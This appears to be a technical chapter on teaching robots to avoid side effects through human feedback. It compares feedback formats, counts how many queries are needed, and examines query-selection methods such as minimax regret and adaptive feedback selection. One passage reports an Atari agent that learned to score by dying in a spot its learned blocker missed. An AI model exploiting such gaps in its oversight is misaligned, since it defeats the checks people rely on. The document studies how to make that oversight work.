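The ranking of the formats changes when harm is unavoidable. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this on box-pushing maps where every path to the goal caused some harm. The driving task had no such case because a car can always slow down at a puddle. Strict approval became less effective because it cannot separate mild harm from severe harm. Suppose two routes are equally long. The first crosses two cells with severe harm, for a true penalty of 20, and the second crosses three cells with mild harm, for a true penalty of 15. After strict approval, the robot treats all harm as severe, so it predicts penalties of 20 and 30 and takes the first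 route, which is worse. After lenient approval, it treats mild harm as harmless, so it predicts 20 and 0 and takes the second.

Demonstrations, by contrast, caught up with the other formats. Saisubramanian and colleagues don't explain why. Possibly it is because a good demonstration shows the least harmful route, which a robot needs when it cannot avoid harm.

In their 2024 simulations, Anand and Saisubramanian also tested severity labels and rankings. Simulated robots crossed a city with grass and puddles, walked through a room with vases, or pushed a box across hazard zones. Corrections again reduced harm with less feedback than the other formats, including approval. Asking about severity made little difference, even though harm was unavoidable in the city and the room with vases. This weakens the case for severity labels, which the problems with strict approval had seemed to support. Rankings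 were less effective on their own, as expected from their false alarms.

Rankings and approval both worked better when combined with corrections. Demonstrations worked better before corrections when the robot pushed a box, but after them in the room with vases. Because the better order is hard to know in advance, Anand and Saisubramanian let the robot choose its feedback format as it learns.

### Every answer as a choice

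Many of the wrong labels arise because the robot has to label each action "harmful" or "safe", even when the answer shows only that one action is no worse than another. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a way to avoid this by treating every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, in which people tend to pick options that lead to a higher reward. Here the reward covers both the task and the harm.

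To interpret an answer, the robot needs the set of options *C* that the person chose from and a grounding function ψ, which translates each option into robot behaviour. If *r* is one possible reward function, the probability that the person picks option *c* is

*P*(*c* | *r*, *C*) = exp(β *r*(ψ(*c*))) / Σ exp(β *r*(ψ(*c*′))),

where the sum runs over all options *c*′ in *C*. The number β describes how reliably the person picks the better option. At 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best.

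The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function. After an answer, it multiplies each probability by the chance that someone with that reward function would have given the answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the robot initially assigns a 50% probability to its owner not caring about the rug and 50% to the owner considering each soiled rug cell as bad as three extra steps. It offers a straight route, with 10 steps and three rug cells, and a clean route, with 14 steps. For an owner who doesn't care, the straight route is as bad as 10 steps, and for one who does, it is as bad as 19. The clean route counts as 14 steps for both. With β at 0.5, an owner who doesn't care would pick the clean route 12% of the time, and one who does would pick it 92% of the time. If the owner picks the clean route, the probability that they care about the rug rises from 50%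 to 89%. With a less reliable owner, at a β of 0.1, it rises only to 61%.

The formats differ in the options the person chooses from. In a comparison, the person chooses between the two routes shown. In a demonstration, they choose from all the routes they could have taken, and in a physical correction, from all the ways they could have pushed the robot. Jeon and colleagues apply the same idea to the off switch. A person who presses it could have done nothing, so the robot learns that they prefer it to stop there rather than carry on. The sentence "Do not go over the water" becomes a choice among the sets of routes that different sentences would describe.

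Jeon and colleagues illustrate the differences with a robot in a grid that contains a rug. The robot learns something about the rug, but not about the goal, from a comparison between two routes that both reach the goal. It learns about both from a demonstration, because some of the routes the person could have taken never reach the goal.

In the state with four actions, a correction to east now means only that east is at least as good as north, south and west. This is true, and it gives the robot no reason to mark south and west as harmful. When the person ranks two safe actions, the robot's beliefs shift a little towards the chosen one, and later answers that favour the other action cancel the shift.

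With this approach, the robot often has to guess which options the supervisor was choosing from, and a wrong guess leads to wrong conclusions. If the supervisor didn't know that the robot could go through the hall, the robot may infer that they object to the hall. Somebody also has to set β, and Jeon and colleagues note that the exact calculation is often intractable. A forest trained on labels is cruder but much easier to build.

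### Comparisons with simulated answers

Most recent comparisons of feedback formats are about reward learning, where the agent has to infer its whole goal from feedback. An agent that already has its task and only needs to learn the penalty for side effects faces an easier problem, so the results may not fully apply to it.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, build on the idea of feedback as choice. They assume a supervisor who never makes a mistake, so each answer rules out every reward function inconsistent with it. A format teaches more if it leaves fewer reward functions. After five queries in a small grid, demonstrations left the fewest and emergency stops left the most. They also proved that, with unlimited answers, comparisons leave strictly fewer than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops.

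The order reverses because one demonstration shows that a route is at least as good as every alternative from the same starting point, while one comparison covers only a single pair. Comparisons, unlike demonstrations, eventually show how the inferior routes rank among themselves. This may also help explain the weak results for demonstrations in 2022, since the box-pushing robot used a demonstration only to check its own moves and ignored what else the demonstration implied.

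A format that is generally weak can still suit a particular hazard. In a second set of grids, which had lava, emergency stops did better than comparisons when the program chose its questions at random. People stop a robot when it is about to enter the lava, but two random routes seldom differ in whether they touch it. The same reasoning applies to rare side effects such as a broken vase.

Larian and colleagues also show that no feedback format can make up for too little variety in the setting. If the only rug in the house lies on the only wooden floor, a robot can't learn there which one its owner wants to protect, however many answers it gets. Weaker formats needed more variety. In the lava grids, a program that chose its questions well used an average of 5.5 layouts with demonstrations and 12 with emergency stops.

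*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six formats in ten simulated environments, mostly walking robots and road traffic. The formats were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. A description gives a value to a group of similar situations, for example "pushing a box over rug is bad". The researchers trained agents on rewards learned from 10,000 pieces of feedback in each format.

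Other formats matched or beat comparisons, the usual choice in this field. Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally did best, although demonstrations did better for a swimming robot. When Metz and colleagues added errors to the feedback, rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those learned from descriptions. However, the descriptions came from a program that sorted situations into groups and averaged the true rewards in each group. The researchers acknowledge that such feedback would be hard to collect from people.

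They also found that accurate rewards did not guarantee good behaviour. The learned rewards closely tracked the true ones for a four-legged robot, but the agent still did poorly. With a humanoid robot, the agent did nearly as well as an expert even though the match was weaker.

Using all the formats at once did not reliably help. Averaging the six learned rewards matched the best single format for a running robot but did no better than the typical format for a walking one. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* also found that no single format was always best, and two of its feedback types had no clear order across tasks.

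### Evidence from real people

The programs in these simulations have access to the right answer, and boredom doesn't affect their responses. Fewer experiments use people, and most of those aren't about side effects.

More detailed feedback is not always better, as Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*. They used about 5,000 computer-generated images, each rated by nine people from 1 to 4. One model learned to predict the average rating directly. Others first predicted up to twelve details, such as whether the image was distorted or showed the right objects, and then combined them into an overall score. The direct model predicted people's ratings of new images better. Its advantage was larger under a fixed budget, assuming each detail costs as much to collect as an overall rating.

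People gave the ratings, but another AI model supplied the details, so poor details may partly explain the result. Detailed feedback did help in a controlled test where Collins and colleagues knew which details mattered. This suggests asking how severe a side effect is only if the categories match what the owner cares about.

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) had more success by asking people for their reasons. After choosing between two examples, people say which features decided their choice, and the program infers that the other features were irrelevant. An owner who prefers the clean route might say that the rug was the reason. The robot can then assume that the owner would still prefer it if the two routes passed on opposite sides of the table, which gives the robot a second comparison without asking another question.

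In tests with pictures of mushrooms and descriptions of flights, the program learned people's goals accurately from fewer comparisons. In an experiment with people, the extra questions did not significantly increase the effort of answering. But choosing mushrooms is an easy task, and the method requires features that a person can name. People would also mislead the program if they left out a reason because it seemed too obvious to mention.

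The closest evidence on side effects is the robot-arm study, in which 30 people used approval, corrections, demonstrations and rankings to teach an arm to avoid fragile objects. They rated approval as the least demanding format. But the study tested only demonstrations on their own, so it does not show how much harm would remain after learning from approval, corrections or rankings alone.

### Matching the format to the situation

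Until someone runs that comparison with people, the choice has to be based mainly on the simulations and on the errors built into each labelling rule. The suggestions below are starting points for a trial.

| Situation | Format to try first | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Someone already watches the robot, and it does harm on its usual route | Corrections | Label only the rejected move and its replacement, and watch again after replanning |
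| The supervisor can answer questions about recorded or simulated moves | Approval | Agree in advance whether to reject mild harm |
| Some harm is unavoidable, and its severity varies | Approval with severity | Agree on examples of mild and severe harm |
| The supervisor can do the task a few times but cannot watch the robot | Demonstrations | Check that the slack allows the demonstrated route |
| The supervisor can tell which of two options is better, but not how bad either is | Rankings | Offer "no difference" as an answer |
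| Harm is rare, sudden and easy to see coming | Emergency stops | Vary the layout, since each stop teaches little about other places |
| The harm has a known price, such as a cleaning bill | Exact penalties | Use the same price list for every answer |
| The person is watching but cannot stop to answer | Gaze, alongside another format | Check that the person isn't simply looking at the hazard |

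## How many answers are needed and which questions to ask

Before collecting any answers, a team can estimate how many questions a robot will have to ask. This estimate helps set the feedback budget, which limits either the number of questions or the total effort they require from the supervisor. The estimate depends first on how rare the harm is.

### A budget for rare harm

Suppose a fraction *p* of all state-action pairs cause the side effect, and the robot asks about pairs at random. Each question misses the harm with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* questions all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful pair, the robot needs

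*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

queries, which is roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small. If 1% of pairs do harm, it needs about 298 queries. If 0.1% do, it needs about 2,990. At ten seconds an answer, 298 queries take about 50 minutes and 2,990 take more than eight hours.

One sighting of a harmful effect is not enough to train a reliable model. With standard bootstrap sampling, about 37% of the trees in a random forest would be trained without that one harmful label. If the label were a mistake, the robot would have learned nothing true about the harm. If 1% of queries show the harm, a 95% chance of at least ten sightings takes about 1,570 queries, or more than four hours of answers. At 0.1%, it takes about 44 hours.

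The team has to guess *p*, often using only a floor plan. If a rug covers 2% of the floor and the robot is pushing the box in half of its possible states, about 1% of pairs soil the rug. Without a floor plan, the team can decide how rare a harm must be before they can ignore it. If the supervisor would object to any harmful pair, then after 298 answers without an objection the team can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of pairs do harm.

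Even if few pairs are harmful, the robot may cause harm on every trip because those pairs lie on its usual route. A supervisor who watches one trip will then see the harm, while random questions could take hours to find it. The calculation therefore applies to harm away from the usual route, or to harm that a new plan might cause.

### How shared features reduce the number

The box-pushing task has 450 states, because the robot may or may not be pushing the box in each of the 225 cells. The forest can distinguish six descriptions of these states, so at least 494 of the 500 random questions with which Saisubramanian and colleagues substantially reduced harm must have repeated a description the robot had already asked about.

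A robot that can list its descriptions could show the supervisor one example of each and finish in a minute. Asking about each description three times would be safer. If the supervisor errs in one answer out of ten and the errors are independent, the majority of three answers is wrong 2.8% of the time. Asking three times still takes only 18 questions, or three minutes.

Learning theory gives a guarantee for random questions too. If each description is either harmful or harmless, six descriptions allow 2⁶ = 64 possible rules. A standard result says that a rule consistent with *n* random answers is wrong on at most a fraction ε of pairs, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

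*n* ≥ (ln(number of rules) + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For an error of 1% and a confidence of 95%, this gives 716 answers, or about two hours. With ten yes-or-no features there are 1,024 descriptions, and the same guarantee requires about 71,300 answers, or nearly 200 hours. The guarantee assumes that one of the rules is right, that every answer is correct, and that the robot will meet the same mix of situations once deployed. The counts are pessimistic, because real harm usually depends on a few features and a forest can use this to learn from fewer answers.

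The saving disappears when the features don't capture the harm, as when the box-pushing robot lost its surface feature, or when only one of two rugs with the same description needs protecting. The team then has to add features, which increases the number of descriptions. A robot that learns directly from camera images has no short list of descriptions, and the early attempts to count human labour involved such agents.

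### Early counts of human labour

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, wanted an agent to learn Atari games without a single catastrophe. One of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked each catastrophic action before it took effect. After about four and a half hours, a neural network trained on those decisions took over the blocking. The researchers broke the human time down as

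time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In the Pong experiment, the bottom of the screen was off limits, and entering it counted as a catastrophe. Each observation took 0.8 seconds, one in 166 was a catastrophe, and the network needed 120 catastrophes, so collecting them took about four hours. Once the agent had learned to stay away from the bottom, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days of uninterrupted watching. An agent that learns quickly can therefore make its supervisor's job longer. For side effects, this means that labels take the least time to collect early, while the agent still tries harmful actions and someone can block them.

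The results depended on how varied the harm was. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agent caused no catastrophes. In Road Runner, where the agent could die in many ways, blocking cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but never eliminated them. Checking old answers can be a far better use of a supervisor's time than giving new ones. An earlier version of the network had done much worse, but after the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in its 20,000 training labels and retrained it, the death rate fell by a factor of 20.

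In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) removed the need for the agent to attempt harm. Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring a simulated 3D arena while trying not to fall off its edge. The researchers used the 15,000 recordings to train a model to generate video of what would happen next. A contractor then watched short generated clips and drew a curve under each to show how good or bad every moment was. Because the falls in these clips were generated, the agent could learn about the edge without going over it.

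The exploration took 160 person-hours and the 700 curves took 10. The agent had 3 to 20 times fewer accidents during training than one that learned by trial and error, which fell more than 900 times even in the best case. However, it ate an average of two of the three apples in the arena, while the trial-and-error agent ate all three. Adding curves beyond about 250 didn't help, so the contractor could have stopped much earlier.

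Rahtz and colleagues' figures also show how easily a time budget can go wrong. They say each curve took about 90 seconds, but 700 curves in 10 hours is 51 seconds each. Their 15,000 recordings lasted at most 15 seconds each, or 62.5 hours in total, but the work took 160 hours. A budget based only on the length of the recordings would have covered less than half of that time. A pilot of 20 or 30 questions, timed from start to finish with breaks and loading included, would give a better estimate.

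### Recent figures from robot learning

The most recent counts come from robots that learn to handle objects while an operator watches and takes over when needed. These robots are learning a whole task, so the counts are not estimates of the feedback needed just to avoid side effects.

In *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the operator first recorded 100 demonstrations of each real-world task. A typical demonstration lasted 10 to 19 seconds, so 100 took about 17 to 31 minutes, not counting time spent resetting the objects. Each later round added 50 or 100 supervised episodes, plus 50 in which the robot worked without help so the researchers could measure its success.

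Other studies measure the share of time a person is in control. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), a trained operator controlled 15–20% of the recorded steps early in training and 0–3% near the end. But the operator still has to watch the remaining steps. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that existing systems generally leave the operator to monitor, decide when to intervene and make the corrections. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises HIL-SERL, which several newer methods build on, for its high labour costs.

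Software can do some of this work. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57% fewer human interventions and an 8.6% higher success rate with a program that detects when the robot is getting nowhere and steers it back. Suppose an operator used to control the robot for 24 minutes of a two-hour session. If all interventions last equally long, that falls to about ten minutes. The operator may still be occupied for the full two hours, so a budget should list hours of watching separately from answers.

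The timing of help matters as well as its amount. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) found that timing significantly affected how well the robots learned, and therefore sets a fixed procedure for the operator. The operator does the whole task for the first three to five episodes, then lets the robot explore by itself after it goes badly off course, and gives another full demonstration only after five failures in a row. Without such a rule, two operators with the same budget may get quite different results.

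The number of answers needed also depends on how accurate they are. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote robot operation supervised training in simulation. Their corrections were better than the robot's own action in only 51.8% to 69.9% of cases, judged by how well the task could go from there. If answers are right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, about 65 answers are needed for a 95% chance that the majority is right. The people in this experiment were judging progress on delicate tasks, and most people would probably do better at noticing that a box is about to soil a rug. Still, a team should measure its supervisors' accuracy in the pilot.

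### Asking where the robot is unsure

In these calculations, the robot could have predicted the answers to most random questions. Active learning tries to avoid such questions by letting the learner choose what to ask, usually the questions whose answers it is least sure about.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning*, used this approach because their feedback was scarce and unreliable. A person wore a cap of electrodes while watching a robot, and a program read from their brain signals whether they had just seen a mistake. It was right only 55% to 73% of the time, and the robot could have at most 1,000 labels. For each action, a neural network estimated the amount of evidence *e* that the action was good or bad, and the robot's confidence was

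*c* = *e* / (*e* + 2).

With no evidence the confidence is 0, and with eight units it is 0.8. The robot asked for feedback only when its confidence was below a threshold, and it learned to reach around an obstacle with less feedback than earlier methods that asked about every move.

This works badly when the robot's predictions are wrong but its measured uncertainty is low. Suppose the box-pushing robot has asked 50 questions, all about bare floor, and the supervisor approved every action. Every tree in its forest was trained only on penalties of 0, so every tree predicts 0 everywhere, including on the rug. If the robot measures its uncertainty by how much the trees disagree, its uncertainty is zero everywhere, and it will never ask about the rug. Uncertainty can help find the boundary of a harm that has already appeared in the supervisor's answers, but it can't be relied on to find the first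 example.

Saunders and colleagues saw a similar failure in Road Runner. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to score more points by dying in the top right corner. The blocking network presumably had no similar examples and did not block it. The researchers suggest that a person could take breaks and return when the agent nears unfamiliar territory, but they warn that an algorithm that decides when to call for oversight "must have no false negatives". That standard is stricter than necessary for a mild side effect such as a dirty rug, but for anything severe it means that human checks should not depend on uncertainty alone.

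One remedy is to ask some questions about situations unlike any the robot has already asked about. Ankile and colleagues do this with the starting positions of objects. They first have the robot retry positions where it has just failed, up to a limit. They then fill the rest of the round with positions as far as possible from every earlier one. The same approach would lead the box-pushing robot to ask about the rug, because the rug's description differs most from that of bare floor.

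Retrying failures is useful when they cluster. One of the researchers' robots succeeded 86% of the time, and 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. If an operator supervises 50 episodes from random positions, about seven will fail. If all 50 start in the difficult quarter, about 27 will fail, so the operator can correct nearly four times as many mistakes. The method keeps exploring because nobody knows in advance exactly where that quarter is. Combined with a learning method that also uses failed episodes, the retry method raised final success on three real tasks by 10 to 34 percentage points over a standard method of learning from corrections. These were failures at the task, but side effects probably cluster too, since a rug or a vase stays in one place.

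Another remedy is to ask about whatever the robot is about to rely on. Rahtz and colleagues did this with their last 200 clips, choosing 100 that the current model rated as highly as possible and 100 that it rated as badly as possible. If the model mistakenly gives a dangerous behaviour a very high rating, that behaviour will probably appear among the highest-rated clips, however confident the model is. Watching the box-pushing robot again after each new plan serves the same purpose.

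Adaptive feedback selection, the method by Anand and Saisubramanian, instead targets critical states, where an answer is expected to correct the penalty function most. But even a large correction may be useless. If no sensible route goes near the cupboard, learning whether the robot may scratch it won't change the route the robot takes.

### Asking only what could change the plan

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, start from that observation. Their agent knows how its actions change each feature of the world, such as the cleanliness of a rug or the position of a chair. It sorts the features into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it is unsure about. Until somebody gives permission, it makes no plan that would change a feature in the third group.

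Suppose a robot has to cross a room and is in doubt about three features. It doesn't know whether it may soil the rug, move a chair or open a closed door. It has four sensible routes:

| Route | What it changes | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Long way round | Nothing | 20 |
| Over the rug | Rug | 13 |
| Over the rug and past the chair | Rug and chair | 10 |
| Through the door | Door | 12 |

If the robot doesn't ask any questions, it takes the long way round. To find out which features to ask about, it first plans as if everything were allowed and gets the ten-step route, which changes the rug and the chair. It then plans again with various combinations of these features locked and finds a plan that changes the door. None of these plans involves the cupboard against the far wall, so the robot has no reason to ask about it.

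Now suppose the owner will answer a question about only two features. The robot could ask about the rug and the chair, the two features that the fastest route affects. If the owner refuses both but would have allowed the door, the robot takes 20 steps, when a better question would have led to a route of 12. The regret is the difference, eight steps. Zhang and colleagues calculate the largest possible regret for each question and choose the question with the smallest maximum, a rule called minimax regret.

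| Features in the question | Worst case for this question | Steps taken | Steps with the best question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rug and chair | Only the door is allowed | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Rug and door | Rug and chair are allowed, door is not | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Chair and door | Rug and chair are allowed, door is not | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The robot therefore asks about the rug and the door. It can use the same measure to decide when to stop asking. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) ends the questions once the regret has dropped to an acceptable level. In this room, whatever the owner answers about the rug and the door, no further question could save more than three steps, so the robot can stop there if the owner doesn't mind up to three extra steps.

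Minimax regret requires no guess about what the owner will say, which is useful in a home the robot has never seen. But it gives full weight to unlikely cases. Suppose owners let robots soil such a rug 95% of the time, move the chair 95% of the time, and open the door 10% of the time. The question about the rug and the chair then leads to 10.6 steps on average, while the question that minimises regret leads to 13.2.

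Zhang and colleagues proved that their algorithm finds the question with the smallest maximum regret. They tested it on 1,500 simulated layouts with ten carpets each. A quicker method that starts from the most valuable route often did as well when the robot could ask about very few carpets or nearly all of them. The algorithm had its largest advantage when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. An engineer could do the calculation by hand for the three doubtful features of one small room, but each additional relevant feature can double the number of combinations to plan for.

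### When no harmless route is known

The robot in the last example could always take the long way round. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) is about an agent with no such fallback. The agent asks about one feature at a time until it either has permission for a complete route or knows that no permitted route exists.

Suppose that in another room, both routes cross a rug, and then one requires the robot to move a chair and the other to open a door. The robot assumes a 50% chance that the owner will allow it to soil the rug, and 60% each for the chair and the door. Asking about the rug first makes sense even though the owner is more likely to say yes to the chair, because a refusal about the rug would rule out both routes at once.

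If the robot asks about the rug first, it stops after one question half the time. Otherwise it asks about the chair and, if the owner refuses, about the door. The average is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 1.7 questions.

If the agent always asks first about the feature most likely to be allowed, it needs 2.24 questions on average. Over a thousand such jobs, people would have to answer 540 fewer questions with the better order.

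Working out the best order exactly takes too long with dozens of features, so Zhang and colleagues turn the task into two set-cover problems, which involve picking items so that every set on a list contains at least one of them. One list holds the features each route would change, here {rug, chair} and {rug, door}. If the owner forbids at least one feature in each of these sets, no acceptable route exists. The other list holds the smallest combinations that would block every route if forbidden, here {rug} and {chair, door}. If the owner allows at least one feature in each of these combinations, the robot has an acceptable route.

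The robot scores each question by the share of each list that the answer is expected to cover. A yes about the rug covers one of the two blocking combinations, and a no covers both routes, so the rug scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75. The chair and the door score 0.5 each. The robot asks about the rug, which is the best choice.

This score can lead to extra questions when refusal is almost certain. If the chance of permission is 90% for the rug but only 10% each for the chair and the door, the rug has the highest score, so the robot asks about it first and needs 2.71 questions on average. It would need only 2.09 if it asked about the chair first and, after a refusal, the door, because those two refusals would rule out every route. Zhang and colleagues' more elaborate method also accounts for the probability that a route exists, and it chooses the better order here. In their simulations,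 both methods came close to the smallest possible number of questions. Both were also much faster than computing the exact best question, which took 41 seconds with 14 carpets.

### What the guarantees assume

With this approach, the robot never has to ask more questions than there are relevant doubtful features, so the room with the rug, chair and door needs at most three. Zhang and colleagues also adapt a theorem that gives a minimum for the average number of questions. In that room, there is a 42% chance that an acceptable route exists, in which case the answers have to cover both blocking combinations. On average, the answers therefore cover at least 0.84 combinations, and a single question covers at most 0.6. Any method thus needs at least 0.84 / 0.6 = 1.4 questions on average, and the best method needs 1.7. The researchers did not prove a limit on how many more questions their own methods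 might need than the best one.

Three or even 40 questions is far fewer than the 298 random ones at the start of this section, but the comparison is uneven because the agent asking feature queries starts with more information. It already has a correct model of how its actions change the world, and somebody has given it a list of things it might damage, including the rug. The 2022 box-pushing robot had no such list. The minimum number of questions also depends on known probabilities of permission, and the guarantees assume that every answer is correct.

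Zhang and colleagues also treat permissions as independent, so a robot allowed to soil one carpet can't infer that it may soil the next. In a building with 40 carpets, it might have to ask about each one. They suggest asking only once about objects the owner is sure to treat alike, such as a set of identical boxes. The box-pushing forest does this automatically when two patches of floor have the same description.

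A practitioner can combine the two approaches by first asking about the listed features, which are few and can each change the plan. The remaining questions can cover randomly chosen situations, shown to the supervisor as a picture or a short simulation, because a person who sees the whole scene may object to something nobody thought to list. About 300 such questions would probably reveal any unlisted harm that affects at least 1% of the robot's state-action pairs.

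## Choosing the format and the situation together

In the methods described so far, an engineer picks one feedback format and the robot picks what to ask about. But the best format can change as the robot learns. Corrections are useful while the robot keeps causing harm on its usual route. Once that stops, a few approvals about other parts of the room may teach it more. Adaptive feedback selection (AFS) chooses both the states to ask about and the format in each round. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) presented AFS in a workshop paper, *Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. They revised it in a preprint the same year and again in a February 2026 journal article, which adds a study with a robot arm. The formulas differ between versions, and some don't work as printed.

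Before it starts, the robot needs a feedback preference model of its supervisor. The model lists the formats the supervisor can use and gives each format *f* a probability ψ(*f*) that they will answer and a cost *C*(*f*) in time or mental effort. The robot then repeats these steps:

1. Group the states into clusters with similar features.
2. Assign more questions to clusters where the latest answers disagreed most with the robot's predictions.
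3. Draw random states from each cluster, at least one per cluster. These are the critical states, where AFS expects answers to correct the penalty function most.
4. Choose one format for the whole batch.
5. If the supervisor answers, add the new labels and retrain the random forest.
6. Subtract the cost of the format from the budget, even if nobody answered.

The loop ends when the budget runs out or, in the journal version, when predictions and answers agree closely enough.

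### Where to ask

AFS measures disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. In the journal version, the divergence for one state is

*D*(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*l*) ln(*p*(*l*) / *q*(*l*)),

where the label *l* is harmless, mild or severe. Here *p*(*l*) is the share of the state's actions with that label after the supervisor's answers, and *q*(*l*) is the share the forest predicted beforehand. The divergence is zero if the shares match and grows as they move apart.

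The journal article works through one position of a robot arm with four possible moves. The forest predicts that all four are harmless, so *q* = [1, 0, 0]. The supervisor then rejects one move. Approval feedback doesn't convey severity, so the robot labels that move severe and the other three harmless, which gives *p* = [0.75, 0, 0.25]. The formula then divides 0.25 by zero, so the divergence is infinite. Anand and Saisubramanian rightly conclude that the robot should ask more questions in that cluster, but an infinite divergence can't be converted into a number of questions. The case isn't rare, because the forest starts out predicting no harm anywhere.

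An engineer can fix this by smoothing the prediction, so that no label has a probability of exactly zero. With *q* = [0.98, 0.01, 0.01], the gap is

0.75 ln(0.75 / 0.98) + 0.25 ln(0.25 / 0.01) ≈ 0.60.

With 0.001 instead of 0.01, it would be about 1.17. The amount of smoothing therefore affects how strongly a single unexpected objection attracts further questions.

The robot averages the gap over the states it sampled from each cluster, then divides the next batch of questions among the clusters in proportion to these averages. Suppose it asks about ten states per round, and three clusters have average gaps of 0, 0.2 and 0.6. Their shares are zero, one quarter and three quarters. After rounding down and applying the minimum of one question per cluster, the clusters get one, two and seven.

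The minimum of one per cluster matters because a robot that is wrongly certain about the rug would otherwise never ask about it. But this minimum only helps if the clustering separates rug from bare floor. That was easy in the simulated city, where the features allowed only three descriptions (concrete, dry grass and grass with a puddle) and Anand and Saisubramanian used three clusters. With one cluster per description, the first batch covers every kind of ground. In a building with hundreds of descriptions, a rare hazard could share a cluster with thousands of harmless states, and the robot would find it only by chance.

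### Which format to use

The robot picks the format with the highest value of

ψ(*f*) / (*V*(*f*) × *C*(*f*)) + √(ln *t* / (*n*(*f*) + ε)),

where *t* is the number of the round, *n*(*f*) is how often the supervisor has answered in that format, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The first part favours formats that are cheap and likely to get an answer. The second part favours formats the robot has seldom used, so that it doesn't settle on one too early.

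*V*(*f*) is the average gap that remains after the forest is retrained on the latest answers in that format. The preprint and the journal article both call it "information gain" and say that the robot maximises it, but it is in the denominator, so a larger *V*(*f*) makes a format less attractive. In the workshop paper, Anand and Saisubramanian call it "information divergence" and explain that a low value means the format helped the robot learn. The formula is therefore what they intended, and the later name is misleading.

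But a small remaining gap doesn't show that the robot learned much. If it asks about bare floor and the supervisor approves, the forest was already right and stays right. *V*(*f*) is then zero, which is the best possible score, even though the answer taught the robot nothing.

The workshop results give some reason to worry about this. When all formats had the same cost and the same chance of an answer, the robot mostly chose approval or approval with severity. Each of those formats, used alone in a room with avoidable vases, led to an F-1 score of 0 for mild harm and 0.40 for severe harm, while corrections with severity scored 1 for both. Anand and Saisubramanian say the robot chose approval because approval can cover any action, while corrections cover only the robot's current plan. That may be part of the reason, but the formula also rewards answers that change little.

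The reduction in the gap that a format produces would make a better numerator. In the robot-arm example, the gap is about 0.60 before retraining. Afterwards, the forest predicts severe harm for one move, mild harm for another and no harm for the other two, which leaves a gap of about 0.30. The numerator would then be about 0.30 for that format and zero for an approval on bare floor.

*V*(*f*) also starts at zero, so the first part of the formula divides by zero for every format. If the program treats the result as infinite, it will try each format until it gets an answer, which is reasonable at first. But if the supervisor ignores requests for demonstrations, the robot may keep asking for them until the budget runs out. The same can happen later whenever the forest matches a batch of answers exactly. Adding a small constant to *V*(*f*) would prevent both problems.

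The choice also depends on the units used to measure cost. The probabilities and costs below come from the workshop paper. The example assumes that the robot is in round 20 and that *V*(*f*) is 0.30 for each format.

| Format | Chance of an answer | Cost | First part | Times answered | Second part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.60 | 5 | 0.40 | 9 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Approval | 0.50 | 9 | 0.19 | 5 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
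| Corrections | 0.70 | 8 | 0.29 | 5 | 0.77 | 1.07 |

Corrections score higher with the original costs. If the engineer divides all the costs by ten, the first part of the score grows tenfold and demonstrations score higher, by 4.58 to 3.69, although nothing about the supervisor has changed. An engineer should therefore test several cost scales in simulation before using the rule with people.

### When to stop asking

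The journal version lets the robot stop early once the gap in every state is below a threshold. In simulation, the robot used less than the full budget of 400 and caused about as much harm as when it used all of it.

However, the gap compares only the number of labels of each kind. Suppose the supervisor has said that moving north onto the rug is severe and that the other three moves are safe, but the forest labels the move south as severe instead. Both sets of labels have one severe move in four, so the gap is zero. The robot stops asking and pushes the box onto the rug.

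The preprint compares labels action by action, so its measure can detect this mistake, but it puts severity labels where the formula needs probabilities. If those labels are the penalties 5 and 10, a robot that predicted severe harm and learns that it is mild gets a gap of 5 ln(5/10), or about −3.5, so a wrong prediction would count as better than a perfect one. The share of judged actions that the forest labels wrongly is a simpler measure that avoids both problems. In the rug example, it is two out of four.

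Only judged actions should count towards the gap. In the robot-arm example, the remaining gap of 0.30 comes from a move that nobody has judged in that state. The forest predicts mild harm for it because the supervisor reported mild harm from the same move in a similar state. If the prediction is right, counting the move penalises the forest for generalising correctly. The journal's algorithm instead gives random starting labels to actions nobody has judged, and a good forest's predictions will differ from many of those labels too.

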